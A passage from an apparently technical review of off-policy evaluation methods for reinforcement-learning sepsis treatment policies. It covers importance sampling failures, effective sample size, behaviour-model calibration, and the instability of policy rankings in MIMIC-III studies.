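Gottesman and colleagues used the 19,275 MIMIC-III patients described earlier, with the same time steps, doses and rewards. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. They then split the patients at random 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, they built a model of patient dynamics from the training set and learned the best policy in that model.

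The study estimated the value of each learned policy in five ways. Four used the test patients: per-decision importance sampling, its weighted form, the doubly robust estimator (DR) and its weighted form (WDR). The fifth was a model-based estimate from the training data.

For comparison, the 2018 test also included value estimates for the clinicians' own policy, a policy of choosing doses at random, and a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor. The last two are plainly bad ways to treat sepsis, so a useful estimator should rank them below the clinicians' policy.

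The researchers kept the 750 clusters fixed, which removed one large source of variation. In a separate check with 100 clusters, they repeated the clustering from four new random starting points and learned a policy each time. The new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies that chose at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time. The same patients and algorithm could therefore produce very different treatment recommendations, and the 50 splits do not capture this variation.

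### Estimates outside the possible range

Every patient's total reward lies between −100 and +100, so the true value of any policy does too. The two unweighted estimators, per-decision importance sampling and DR, gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside this range.

A single patient can cause such an error. The learned policy gives one treatment per state, and b is the estimated probability that clinicians would give that treatment. If a patient's treatment matches the policy at every step, the patient's weight is the product of 1/b over all steps. If b is 0.2 at each of 13 steps, the weight is 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. In a test set of 3,855 patients, one survivor with that weight would put the importance sampling estimate at about 16 million.

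Estimates this extreme suggest that the behaviour probabilities were wrong, on top of any bad luck in sampling. The analysis probably treated some of the clinicians' actual choices as much less likely than they were. If 0.2 were the correct probability at each step, only one patient in 1.2 billion would match at all 13 steps, so finding one among 3,855 would be very unlikely. Correct weights also average at most 1 in the long run, so at most one sample in a thousand can have an average weight above 1,000.

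The weighted estimators gave more realistic values, but rescaling the weights adds no information to the sample. Gottesman and colleagues therefore took the wild unweighted results as a warning that the weighted ones might be unreliable too.

The same problem still appears in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the November 2026 study, which scaled its rewards so that every true value lies between −1 and 1. Its weighted doubly robust estimator gave two values outside that range: −1.50 for random dosing and 1.02 for one version of the study's own system. The researchers' preferred version scored 0.88, which is within the range, but the effective sample size was only 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient held two-thirds of the total weight.

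### How the matching patients disappear

On average across the splits, 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The ESS formula would probably have given a much lower number, because a matched patient's weight grows whenever clinicians might have chosen another treatment, which makes the weights very unequal.

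The number of matching patients falls exponentially with the length of stay. If clinicians have a 70% chance of choosing the policy's treatment at each step, independently of earlier steps, the share of patients who match for 13 steps is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. The table applies the same calculation to other rates of agreement and lengths of stay, for a test set of 3,855 patients.

| Agreement at each step | Still matching after 4 steps | After 13 steps | After 20 steps |
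|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,529 | 980 | 469 |
| 70% | 926 | 37 | 3 |
| 50% | 241 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

At 70% agreement, a patient who stays for four steps is about 25 times as likely to match as one who stays for 13, so the matched patients are mostly those with short stays. Gottesman and colleagues found that matched patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps (about 15 hours), compared with 13 steps (52 hours) for the whole cohort.

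To check whether the learned policy had strayed too far from normal practice, the researchers evaluated a policy that always gives the treatment clinicians most often gave in each state, which is as close to the clinicians as a policy with one treatment per state can get. Only 167 patients, about 4% of the test set, received treatment that matched this policy throughout their stay, and their average stay was six steps. Off-policy evaluation needs clinicians to treat similar patients differently, but over a long stay that variation leaves very few patients whose treatment matched any one policy throughout.

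Even with equal weights, 25 patients would be too few for a useful estimate. If 21% of such patients die, as in the whole cohort, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for mortality is roughly 5% to 37%. At the same matching rate, finding 1,000 matches would take a test set of about 154,000 patients. Smit and colleagues, who cite this experiment, warn that adding a database may help even less, since its clinicians may not have treated patients as the policy recommends. Very large cohorts can still have a small ESS. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), the subject of the stroke section, reports an ESS of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, using the standard formula.

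More patients have a non-zero weight when the policy gives several treatments some probability, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating such policies. The weights can still become very uneven. Suppose there are two treatments, clinicians choose each half the time, and the target policy gives the first with probability 0.75. Each step multiplies a patient's weight by 1.5 or 0.5. After 13 steps, a patient who always received the first treatment has a weight of 195, while one who received it six times has a weight of 0.09. All 3,855 patients would have a non-zero weight, but the ESS would be about 212.

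*State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) proves a general version of this. Whenever the two policies differ, the expected logarithm of the weight falls with each additional step included. Typical weights therefore shrink towards zero, while a few very large ones keep the average at 1. Small differences between policies are enough to cause this. In the November 2026 study, a network trained only to imitate clinicians had an ESS of 2.46 out of 500, because its slight departures from the estimated behaviour policy multiplied over the stay.

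Sun and Tang softened their policies more gently than the AI Clinician team had. They gave the recommended treatment a probability of 0.9 and divided the other 0.1 among all treatments in proportion to clinicians' estimated use of them, so each mismatched dose divides a patient's weight by ten. Even so, the WIS estimates for their candidate policies were close to the maximum of 100 when the ESS was small, and declined as the ESS rose. Only 5.9% of their patients died, so a group of ten would all survive more than half the time, and a near-perfect score from so few patients is weak evidence that a policy is good. Shorter time steps also lowered the ESS, which reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps.

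### Why never treating came first

The weighted per-decision estimator gave the highest value to the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues traced this to the patients who remained in the calculation. Under this policy, a patient who receives even one dose has a weight of zero. Patients who go through a whole stay without either treatment are at lower risk, and the estimate for all patients was based on their survival alone.

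This can happen even if all patients look the same on arrival. In a hypothetical group of 100 such patients, none is treated in the first four hours. Sixty then improve and 40 deteriorate. Clinicians treat all 40 who deteriorate and none of the others, and 57 of the 60 untreated patients survive. WIS estimates the survival rate under no treatment at 57 ÷ 60, or 95%. If only ten of the other 40 would have survived untreated, the true rate is 67%.

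Importance weights are supposed to correct for this kind of selection. If clinicians had left one of the 40 untreated, that patient would have had a weight of 40 and represented the whole group. The estimate would have depended heavily on one person but been right on average over many large samples. When clinicians treat every deteriorating patient, no untreated patient can represent that group, and rescaling spreads its weight over the patients who improved. This is a lack of support, and coarse states can hide it, as in the earlier example of the 80 mildly ill patients.

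Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe the same danger for a policy that withholds treatment only from critically ill patients. Clinicians rarely do that, so most patients who died would have weights close to zero, and the estimate would leave out most of the negative rewards. The researchers put their own off-policy results in a supplement and relied mainly on medical knowledge and a model of the circulation to argue that their policy was reasonable. This avoids a misleading number but leaves the policy's effect on survival unestimated, and they did not claim that it would improve outcomes.

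Discounting can also raise an estimate when matched patients have short stays. With a discount factor of 0.95, a survivor contributes about 51 points after 13 steps and about 83 after 3.7. At the cohort's death rate of 21%, patients with stays of 3.7 steps would average about 48 points, compared with 30 for stays of 13 steps. A policy could therefore gain 18 points without preventing any deaths, just because the patients who matched it had shorter stays. The real effect was probably smaller, since matched patients with longer stays tend to have larger weights.

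*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, shows how strongly trajectory length can affect a comparison between policies. In its artificial problem, each run has either two steps or 80, with equal probability, and the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random. One target policy collects nearly all the available reward in short runs and is worth about 1.4. The other does so in long runs and is worth about 40. In simulations, the median WIS estimate was 1.98 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second. The long runs almost never matched either policy closely enough to get noticeable weight, so the estimates reflected only the short runs.

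As a remedy, Doroudi and colleagues apply WIS separately to trajectories of each length and combine the results according to how common each length is. This works well when length doesn't depend on the policy, but in intensive care, treatment affects length by changing how soon patients recover or die. They propose an approximate correction for such cases and say that it needs more work.

### The model's optimism

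The model-based estimates varied much less from split to split, but they were far too high. A formula from the paper makes this easy to check. If T is the average number of steps and m is the share of patients who die, then:

V ≈ 0.95ᵀ × [ 100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m ]

With T at 13 and m at 0.21, this gives the clinicians a value of about 30, as worked out earlier. That agrees with the estimate for the clinicians' policy, which was precise because every patient contributes to the estimate when the target policy is the behaviour policy. If nobody died and stays lasted as long, the value would be about 51. The model's value for the learned policy was about 70.

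To reach 70 with no deaths, 0.95ᵀ would have to equal 0.7, so T would be ln 0.7 ÷ ln 0.95, or about seven steps. The model's estimate therefore implies that the policy would save every patient and cut the average stay from 52 hours to 28. If 5% of patients still died, the average stay would have to fall to about five steps.

Using the average stay is a simplification, because discounting gives a higher value to a mixture of short and long stays than to stays of equal length with the same average. But this cannot explain the gap. Stays in these data had at most 20 steps, and even if everyone survived, the most extreme mixture of one-step and 20-step stays with an average of 13 would have a value of only about 58.

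Part of the optimism comes from using the same model to choose the policy and to estimate its value. In each state, the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest predicted value, and some predictions are based on very few patients. If a treatment's true survival rate is 70% and clinicians gave it to three patients in a state, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three survived. In that case the model predicts 100% survival, and the algorithm picks this treatment over a common one with a well-established rate of 80%. The policy's estimated value then includes the same error that led to the choice.

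Gottesman and colleagues saw a version of this in the sickest patients. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so they contained no evidence against withholding treatment.

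A doubly robust estimator should correct a model like this, but it can do so only through patients who match the policy. For a policy with one treatment per state, Thomas and Brunskill's weighted form works roughly as follows:

WDR estimate ≈ average prediction for all patients + weighted average over matched patients of [ actual reward − predicted reward ]

Suppose the model predicts an average of 70 for the 3,855 patients. For the 25 who match, it predicts an average of 80, and their actual average is 78. The WDR estimate is 70 − 2 = 68. The estimate would be the same even if the predictions for the other 3,830 were 40 points too high. If the matched patients are mostly low-risk people with short stays, the model may be quite accurate for them but very inaccurate for everyone else.

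Under WDR, the learned policy seemed to do best of the four. Its estimates were fairly tightly grouped, and the middle half of them lay above the clinicians' average, while the estimates for random dosing and no treatment spread well below it. But the medians of all four policies were fairly close, and the learned policy's apparent advantage disappeared under the weighted per-decision estimator, which doesn't use the model. Gottesman and colleagues concluded that the model's optimistic bias had carried over into WDR's estimates.

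The argument for this is stronger than the direct evidence. For the learned policy, the two weighted estimators had about the same average and differed mainly in that WDR varied less. In this experiment, the model may have done more to make the estimate look precise than to raise it. The weighted per-decision average is also an unreliable baseline, because it depends on the same few patients with short stays. The spread over the 50 splits understates the uncertainty, because all the splits came from the same cohort and each patient appears in about ten of the test sets.

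The same concern applies to the November 2026 study. It reported that its preferred policy was worth 0.214 more than the clinicians' policy under WDR, and that fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the policy. But both estimates use the same regression, and the correction that WDR adds depends on an ESS of about two patients. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the regression is right.

### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

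Some researchers had avoided importance weights with a simpler method. For each patient, they subtracted the dose the policy recommended from the dose given, then plotted mortality against the difference. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero and rises on either side, the plot forms a U, which appears to show that patients did best when their clinicians happened to follow the policy. The AI Clinician paper included such a plot.

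Gottesman and colleagues made the plot for their learned policy and got the expected U shape for both fluids and vasopressors. They got much the same shape for random dosing and for no treatment. For vasopressors, they could not distinguish the three curves.

The no-treatment policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the recommended and actual doses is the dose the patient received. Clinicians give higher doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so mortality would rise with this difference even if every dose had helped.

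The other policies produce nearly the same plot because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Each drug had one level for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses given. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical doses in the lower three quartiles were close to zero on the scale of the plot. If a patient received 2,000 ml of fluid and the policy recommended 100 ml, the difference is 1,900 ml, which is almost the same point on the plot as the 2,000 ml difference under the no-treatment policy. Only a recommendation of the highest level moves the point far from its position under the no-treatment policy.

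Dose levels of equal width would reduce this effect, but nearly all observations would then fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the patients who needed the most treatment. The confounding would also remain, because the sickest patients would still receive the largest doses.

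## Estimating what clinicians would have done

The impossible values in the 2018 test pointed to errors in the behaviour probabilities, which form the denominator of every importance weight. A chart may show that a patient received a high dose of norepinephrine, but not whether nine in ten clinicians would have given that dose or only one in fifty. Researchers estimate this probability with a model that predicts treatment from the patient's state.

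### Errors in small probabilities

If clinicians give the policy's recommended treatment to 2% of patients in some state, but the model estimates 1%, the weight for that step is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 instead of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. The same error of one percentage point hardly matters for a common treatment, where an estimate of 49% instead of 50% raises the weight by only 2%. These errors therefore matter most when a policy departs from usual care. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes off-policy evaluation as sensitive to such departures, especially with importance sampling.

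These errors multiply over a stay. If the model's estimate is half the true probability at three steps, the patient's weight is eight times too large, and after ten such steps it is 1,024 times too large. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the true probability is 0.02 and the model's estimate is 0.01 for half the patients and 0.03 for the rest, the estimates are right on average, but the weights are 100 and 33, which average 67 instead of 50. After five such steps, the average weight is more than four times too large. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reports that the largest cumulative weight in the stroke registry discussed in a later section was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

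Weighted importance sampling (WIS) rescales the patients' weights, which cancels any error that is proportionally the same for every patient, such as every weight being twice as large as it should be. Errors that differ between patients remain, as when the model of clinicians' decisions is accurate for mild cases and poor for severe ones.

Leaving a patient's recent treatment out of the model can cause very large errors of this kind. Clinicians don't usually start and stop a vasopressor every four hours, so a patient who is off the drug will probably stay off it. Suppose that at each step, a patient off the drug has a 0.95 chance of staying off, and a patient on it has a 0.05 chance of coming off. If half the patients in a state are on the drug and the model doesn't include the previous dose, it estimates a 0.5 chance that any of them will be off the drug at the next step. Under a policy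 that withholds vasopressors, a patient who stays off the drug for 12 steps should have a weight of about 1.9, but the model's estimates produce a weight of 4,096.

When the missing information is in the chart, a simple model may be able to use it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) describes a comparison of ways to represent patients' histories in four clinical tasks, including sepsis care. Interpretable models given recent information and a few summaries of earlier data performed about as well as black-box models.

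Estimated probabilities can give more accurate results than the true ones. In the earlier lottery example, importance sampling with the true 0.1 chance of treatment gave an impossible survival rate of 1.1. With the observed rate of 0.13, the 11 treated survivors give 11 ÷ 0.13 ÷ 100, or about 0.85, because the observed rate accounts for how many patients happened to be treated. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the evaluation data often gave a lower mean squared error than the true probabilities, and often did better than probabilities estimated from separate data.

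This benefit depends on a model that fits the data without memorising it. A model flexible enough to memorise the records would assign a probability close to 1 to every treatment a patient received. Patients who matched the policy would then all have a weight of about 1, and the estimate would no longer adjust for how sick they were.

### How well the models are calibrated

*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) studies the effect of these errors directly. It focuses on *calibration*, which is how closely a model's probabilities match the true ones. A model can predict the most likely treatment well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose clinicians withhold vasopressors from 70% of patients in a state. A model that puts this probability at 0.70 and one that puts it at 0.99 both predict "no vasopressor", and both are right 70%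 of the time. But the second model puts the probability of giving the drug at 0.01 instead of 0.30, so a patient who received it has a weight 30 times too large.

The team first used an artificial navigation task in which the true behaviour policy was known. At each of 15 steps, an agent on a two-dimensional map could move in one of four directions or stay put, with a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. The researchers estimated the behaviour policy with a *k-nearest-neighbours* model, which finds the most similar recorded situations and counts which actions followed. They varied the model's accuracy by changing the number of neighbours and the amount of training data.

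An average error of only 0.06 in the behaviour model's probabilities could change the WIS estimate by more than 50% from its value with the true probabilities. This figure excludes the estimator's other errors.

The second task used real sepsis patients and the usual 25 dose combinations. The true treatment probabilities were unknown, so Raghu and colleagues built a benchmark by assuming that clinicians treat physiologically similar patients alike. For each test patient, they found the 150 most similar patients in the test set and counted the treatments those patients received. Their similarity measure gave double weight to features such as blood pressure, lactate and the SOFA score.

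They then compared four behaviour models with this benchmark: logistic regression, which predicts treatment from a weighted sum of the patient's measurements; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; a neural network; and a fast approximate version of k-nearest neighbours. The table gives each model's average *total variation distance* from the benchmark, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong treatments. It is 0% for a perfect match and 100% if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

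| Behaviour model | SOFA 0–4 | SOFA 5–9 | SOFA 10–13 | SOFA 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 13% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| Random forest | 21% | 25% | 31% | 34% |
| Logistic regression | 25% | 27% | 31% | 36% |
| Neural network | 21% | 25% | 40% | 43% |

All four models were less accurate for the sickest patients than for the mildest cases. The neural network's accuracy fell the most, and some of its predictions were confident and wrong. Accuracy is especially important for the sickest patients because they are the most likely to die, and a better policy might help most in treating severe shock.

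The nearest-neighbour model had an advantage, though, because the benchmark was also a nearest-neighbour estimate. If clinicians treated two patients differently for a reason that the similarity measure missed, the model and the benchmark could be wrong in the same way, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The benchmark is also imprecise, so even a perfect model would not score zero. If clinicians chose evenly among eight treatments, an estimate from 150 neighbours would be about 9% away from the true probabilities on average.

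In a further test, Raghu and colleagues compared value estimates with patients' actual outcomes. They divided the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the value of the treatment pattern in the other, whose average outcome they knew. They used the form of WIS that Doroudi and colleagues had proposed, which handles each length of stay separately. When they divided the patients at random, the mean squared error was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network.

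In a harder version, one group contained half the patients who had never received a vasopressor, and the other contained everyone else. The nearest-neighbour model had the lower error, 2.04 against 4.65. This supports the model, but the comparison is flawed because the two groups differed in how sick they were as well as in how clinicians treated them. The average outcome in one group is therefore not what its treatment pattern would have achieved in the other.

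The behaviour model made almost no difference to the doubly robust estimates. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the regression dominating the estimates. That explanation fits the harder version, where the regression alone had an error of 3.87 and the doubly robust estimator 3.90. It fits the random division less well, because adding the weighted correction there raised the regression's error from 0.177 to about 2, even though the two groups had received nearly the same treatment.

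Researchers often limit such damage by capping the weights. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, estimated clinicians' choices with logistic regression, and its formula caps each step's ratio at 10. For a policy that always gives one treatment, the capped weight is 10 whether clinicians gave that treatment 1% or 2% of the time. The cap removes the doubling, but it also reduces the correct weight of 50, so patients who received a rare treatment count for too little. Weights can still grow large because the ratios are multiplied across steps, and three steps capped at 10 can produce a weight of 1,000.

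Another remedy is to correct the weights after estimating them. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on two non-medical benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated value from 2.99 to 0.710 on D4RL, a collection of mostly simulated control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The gains are large, but neither benchmark tests what happens when clinicians act on information missing from the record.

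### The AI Clinician under four behaviour models

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), by Anton Matsson and Fredrik Johansson, examined how the choice of model for the behaviour policy affects the estimated values of two treatment policies, the AI Clinician and a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor. Matsson and Johansson estimated the behaviour policy with logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks. The random forest and both networks led to comparable values, but logistic regression led to different ones.

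Logistic regression is also a common choice. Unless researchers add extra terms, the estimated odds of treatment rise or fall steadily as a measurement increases. But clinicians often work with thresholds, such as a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, and a smooth curve will underestimate the chance of treatment on one side of the threshold and overestimate it on the other. Matsson (2023), in *Understanding and Evaluating Policies for Sequential Decision-Making*, gives another example from rheumatoid arthritis. Doctors don't give some drugs to patients with certain other illnesses, and logistic regression may not capture such a rule.

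The agreement among the other three models makes it somewhat less likely that a quirk of one model produced the result. But all three learned from the same recorded measurements, so if clinicians responded to something that wasn't recorded, all three would be wrong in similar ways.

The zero-drug policy looked good in this study too, and Matsson and Johansson gave the same basic reason as Gottesman and colleagues, which is that the sicker patients received drugs and so dropped out of the estimate. A poor behaviour model can make this worse. The few severely ill patients who went untreated have to represent all the others, and they can do so only if the model correctly estimates how unusual their treatment was.

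In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and clinicians decide once for each patient whether to give a vasopressor. They leave 400 of the mild cases untreated, and 380 of those survive. They leave only 20 of the severe cases untreated, and 8 of those survive. Among the patients who receive the drug, 95 of 100 mild cases and 336 of 480 severe cases survive. Overall survival under the clinicians' decisions is 81.9%. The table gives the WIS estimate of survival if no one were treated, under three behaviour models.

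| Estimated chance of no treatment, mild / severe | Weight, mild / severe | ESS | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.04 (correct) | 1.25 / 25 | 76 | 67.5% |
| 0.70 / 0.14 | 1.43 / 7.14 | 278 | 84.0% |
| 0.42 / 0.42 | 2.38 / 2.38 | 420 | 92.4% |

With the correct probabilities, withholding the drug is clearly worse than the clinicians' care. The second model correctly predicts that severe cases usually receive treatment, but it underestimates the difference in treatment rates between severe and mild cases enough to make the zero-drug policy look better. The third model does not account for severity. It would still pass a simple calibration check, because it estimates that 42% of patients go untreated and 42% do. Researchers therefore need to check the probabilities separately for mild and severe cases.

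Matsson and Johansson designed their behaviour model to make such problems easier to see. It estimates the probability of a treatment by comparing a patient's history with those of a few real patients, called *prototypes*, and gives more influence to the closest ones. For each prototype, a doctor can compare the clinicians' usual treatment with the policy's recommendation. For some groups of patients, the treatments the AI Clinician recommended at the first step were ones that clinicians had rarely given them. From the start of the stay, the weights are therefore sensitive to small errors.

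The poster *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation* also estimates what would happen if clinicians followed the AI Clinician for the first four hours and then treated patients as usual. This requires only one ratio per patient, instead of a product of ratios over the whole stay. The researchers divided the estimated value among the prototypes to see which kinds of patients gained, and reported that no type benefited greatly. The policy could still help later in the stay, so this result doesn't refute the original estimate of 84.5. But it is more reliable than that estimate, and it gives no sign of a large benefit from the first dose.

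Prototypes make the model less flexible, because it has to describe every patient through a few examples. Matsson suggests using a small number of prototypes to understand how the policies differ, and then, if necessary, a more flexible model to calculate the weights. Even then, errors can be large. In a test with a sepsis simulator, where the true value was known and rewards were +1 or −1, the mean error was 0.40, which without discounting is equivalent to 20 percentage points of survival.

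### A larger effective sample from the same patients

Suppose researchers evaluate one policy on the same patients with two behaviour models. The first uses smoothed counts, which are the number of times clinicians gave each treatment in each state plus a small amount, so that no treatment has a probability of zero. The second is a random forest. The effective sample size is 4 with the smoothed counts and 50 with the random forest.

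The ESS rises more than twelvefold only because changing the behaviour model makes the denominators of the weights more even. The patients, their treatments and their outcomes stay the same, and so does the set of patients whose doses matched the policy.

A random forest may improve on counts because it can use differences between patients that the state leaves out. Counts give every patient in a state the same probability of treatment. If clinicians gave a treatment to 5% of patients in a state, but to 60% of those with very low blood pressure, then 0.6 is the better probability for the patients with very low blood pressure. Using it lowers each of their weights from 20 to 1.7, and the ESS rises because the probabilities are more accurate.

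The forest could also raise the ESS by smoothing away real differences. Averaging many trees tends to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. If a true probability of 0.02 becomes 0.05, the weight falls from 50 to 20. In the example of mild and severe cases above, the ESS rose from 76 to 420 while the estimate went from correct to 25 points too high. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* gives the extreme case, in which the target policy is identical to the estimated behaviour policy. Every weight is then 1 and the ESS equals the full 500 patients, however inaccurate the behaviour model is.

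The ESS alone therefore can't show which of the two models is better. A more useful test would compare predicted and actual treatment rates in patients neither model had seen, especially for the sickest and for the treatments the policy recommends. If the random forest predicted those rates better, its higher ESS would be a reason for more confidence.

Even an ESS of 50 is small. Suppose rewards run from −100 to +100, as they did for the AI Clinician, and WIS values the policy at 50 and the clinicians' care at 38. With an ESS of 50, the standard error of the policy's estimated value could be about 12 points, as large as the apparent gain. With an ESS of 4, it could be about 43 points. Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't use behaviour probabilities, so the choice between counts and a forest cannot affect it, but its estimate depends on how well the regression predicts outcomes for treatments that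 clinicians seldom gave.

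## Seventeen thousand evaluations in which the ranking of policies changed

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policies for treating sepsis and found that their ranking changed with the estimator, the reward and the group of patients. The choice of estimator would matter less if every estimator ranked the policies the same way. In some settings, choosing doses at random scored higher than every reinforcement learning algorithm they tested.

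### Ten policies and three rewards

The study used MIMIC-III patients, four-hour steps and the usual 25 dose combinations. Five of its ten policies ignore the patient's condition. One gives no drugs, one gives the highest level of both drugs, and one chooses between those two extremes with equal probability. Another chooses among all 25 combinations with equal probability, and the fifth chooses each combination as often as clinicians did overall. A sixth policy imitates clinicians' decisions.

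The other four come from reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value for each treatment and picks the treatment with the highest value. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of treatments that are rare in the records, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among treatments similar to recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without relying on the values of unrecorded treatments.

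Luo and colleagues scored each policy on nine measures. Five were value estimates: WIS, three variants of WIS and a doubly robust (DR) estimate. The other four measured how closely the recommended doses matched the doses given. The evaluation covered 13 patient groups and three rewards, for 3,510 combinations in all, or 17,550 with five random seeds. All of them use the same test set, 15% of one cohort, so they provide much less evidence than 17,550 independent evaluations would.

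The first reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The second is +15 for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments at each step for changes in the SOFA score and in lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. The third subtracts a risk between 0 and 1 at each step, based on the early-warning score NEWS2, and one further point for death. A policy could score well on this third reward without saving lives, because a patient who dies after three steps loses at most 4 points, whereas a survivor with a steady risk of 0.4 over 18 steps loses about 6.6 after discounting.

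The table gives the results for the whole test set. The last row is the average return that patients actually had under their clinicians' care.

| Policy | WIS, survival reward | WIS, SOFA reward | WIS, NEWS2 reward | DR, survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.95 |
| Highest doses | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 | −0.38 |
| No drugs or highest doses | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.66 |
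| Random, equal chances | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 | −0.58 |
| Random, clinicians' frequencies | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 | −0.49 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 | −0.54 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 | −0.35 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 | −0.51 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 | −0.54 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 | −0.95 |
| Clinicians (observed) | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 | 61.54 |

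Under WIS, CQL ranks first on the survival reward, but both random policies beat all four learned policies on the SOFA reward. DQN falls from second place to eighth when the reward changes from survival to SOFA. Even CQL's first place on the survival reward is doubtful, since it leads equal-chance random dosing by 2.6 points and its estimate varied by about 3 points between seeds.

Some changes in ranking between rewards are legitimate, because the algorithms learned a new policy for each reward and the rewards measure different things. Lu, Shahn and colleagues had already found in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) that the sepsis policy learned by one algorithm changed with the reward, the treatment history included in the state, the type of network and even the random seed. Sun and Tang found that the length of the time step also matters.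 Conflicting results from different estimators for the same policy and reward are clearer evidence of a problem with the evaluation.

### The patient behind 84.29

On the survival reward, WIS estimates a higher value for nine of the ten policies than for the clinicians' care, including the policy of giving no drugs. Four policies have the same estimated value, 84.29, which is the return of one survivor whose stay lasted 18 steps (100 × 0.99¹⁷, with a discount factor of 0.99). Three of these four also share a value under each of the other two rewards, where returns depend on a patient's measurements at every step. Almost all the weight for these three policies must therefore have fallen on the same patient.

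The policy that doses at random, at the frequencies clinicians used, has an estimated value of 86.87. This equals 100 × 0.99¹⁴, the return of a survivor with a 15-step stay. The policy outranks the no-drug policy only because the survivor who dominates its estimate left three steps earlier than the survivor who dominates the no-drug estimate.

Capping each patient's weight at 1 left these values unchanged, because all the other weights together were negligible. But when Luo and colleagues averaged WIS over 100 bootstrap samples, the estimated value of random dosing at clinicians' frequencies fell from 86.87 to 54.60, and its rank fell from third to ninth. A bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of omitting the patient with the largest weight, and the estimate then depends on whoever has the next-largest weight.

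The problem is worse in small groups. Among patients whose risk fell fastest but fluctuated a lot, WIS gave 88.59 for a policy that chose each dose with equal probability and −94.02 for one that chose doses at random with the same frequencies as clinicians. The observed return was 78.97.

In the same subgroup, but with the NEWS2 reward, CQL scored −1.90 and imitation −3.01, compared with an observed −3.41 for the clinicians. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular groups of patients. The evidence is weak, because choosing doses uniformly at random also scored better than the clinicians, at −3.14. The subgroups also depend on how a patient's risk changed during the stay, which a doctor cannot know in advance and which treatment affects.

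Better calibration of the behaviour policy did not solve the problem. The researchers used temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Four of the five simple policies still beat the clinicians on the survival and SOFA rewards. The scaling moved more probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the largest weights grew. A single adjustment also cannot correct a model that is accurate for mild cases and poor for severe ones.

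The DR estimates rank the policies very differently from the WIS estimates. On the survival reward, always giving the highest doses ranks last under WIS but second under DR. It also ranks second under DR on the other two rewards. However, these DR estimates look faulty. All ten lie between −1 and 0 on a scale where the clinicians' care is worth 61.54. They also lie between −1 and 0 with the SOFA reward, although its final reward is less than a sixth as large.

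The regression may explain the poor doubly robust results. Its errors clustered around 100 points with the survival reward and 15 with the SOFA reward, as they would if it predicted roughly zero just before a patient survived or died. Luo and colleagues also trained it on the treatments clinicians gave next, instead of those the target policy would give, so even a good fit would have estimated the value of returning to ordinary care after one step. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this implementation than against doubly robust estimation in general.

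### Where fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies well

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids that second mistake because its regression uses the treatments the target policy would choose. The best evidence for FQE comes from Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a set of policies from simulated sepsis patients, ranked them with several estimators and compared each ranking with the policies' true values in the simulator. A *rank correlation* of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

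| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Model-based evaluation | 0.66 |
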